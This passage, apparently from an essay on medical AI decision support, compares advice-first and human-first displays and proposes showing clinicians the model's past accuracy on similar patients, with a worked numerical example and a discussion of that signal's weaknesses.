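These results conflict less than they seem to. Showing the advice first probably makes doctors follow it more, so they catch fewer of the model's errors but are more accurate overall if the model is better than they are. Human-first systems protect independent judgement but lead doctors to reject more good advice. They make most sense where doctors are already accurate and a wrong diagnosis would be dangerous, and least sense where the model is far better than its users, as in the ultrasound experiment. Recording a judgement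 first also takes time, which is manageable for a radiologist reading a scan, but a nurse cannot write down a risk for every patient on the ward every 15 minutes.

### Showing how the model did on similar cases

Another alternative is to tell the doctor how often the model's alerts have been right for similar patients. For the 72-year-old with raised lactate, the screen might read, "Of the last 50 similar patients with this alert, 12 deteriorated." This doesn't explain how the model works, but it gives the doctor the information that matters most when deciding whether to act.

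The invented example from the start of the section shows how much such a signal could help. Suppose the software can divide the 100 cases into 60 where similar past advice was usually right and 40 where it was often wrong. In the first group, the model is right 57 times, and clinicians follow 90% of its advice. In the second group, it is right 23 times, and they follow half of its advice.

| | Correct in the 80 right-advice cases | Correct in the 20 wrong-advice cases | Total |
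|---|---|---|---|
| Follow 70% of all advice | 70.4 | 3.6 | 74.0 |
| Follow 90% of all advice | 76.8 | 1.2 | 78.0 |
| Follow 90% or 50%, depending on the signal | 73.1 | 5.3 | 78.4 |

Clinicians give about as many correct answers in total with the signal as with the persuasive explanation, but more than four times as many when the advice is wrong. The signal provides no information about individual predictions. The gain depends entirely on whether past performance separates good advice from bad and whether clinicians respond to the difference.

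The experiments reviewed here did not test this display directly. The software in the skin experiment showed only similar images with the diagnosis it had predicted, whereas a reliability signal has to include the similar cases that the model got wrong. In that experiment, when the advice was wrong, lay people who saw the similar images did worse than those who saw the prediction alone.

The closest evidence comes from two studies, both in Jackson and colleagues' review, of models that display their own certainty. In one, displaying certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but they did worse when the AI was highly certain, possibly because they stopped checking it. In the other, experts benefited from explanations when the AI was uncertain, while non-experts did not. A model can report high certainty and still be wrong about a whole group of patients, but a record of its past cases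 would reveal these errors once the outcomes were known.

The record also has weaknesses. Twelve out of 50 is 24%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%. Narrowing the definition of "similar" makes the cases more relevant but leaves fewer of them. A poor choice of features for judging similarity would group our patient with people whose lactate rose for different reasons. If staff treated some earlier patients because of the alert and prevented them from deteriorating, those alerts would look false. The display would be least informative for an unusual patient, who has few precedents, so it should show the number of similar cases as prominently as the success rate.
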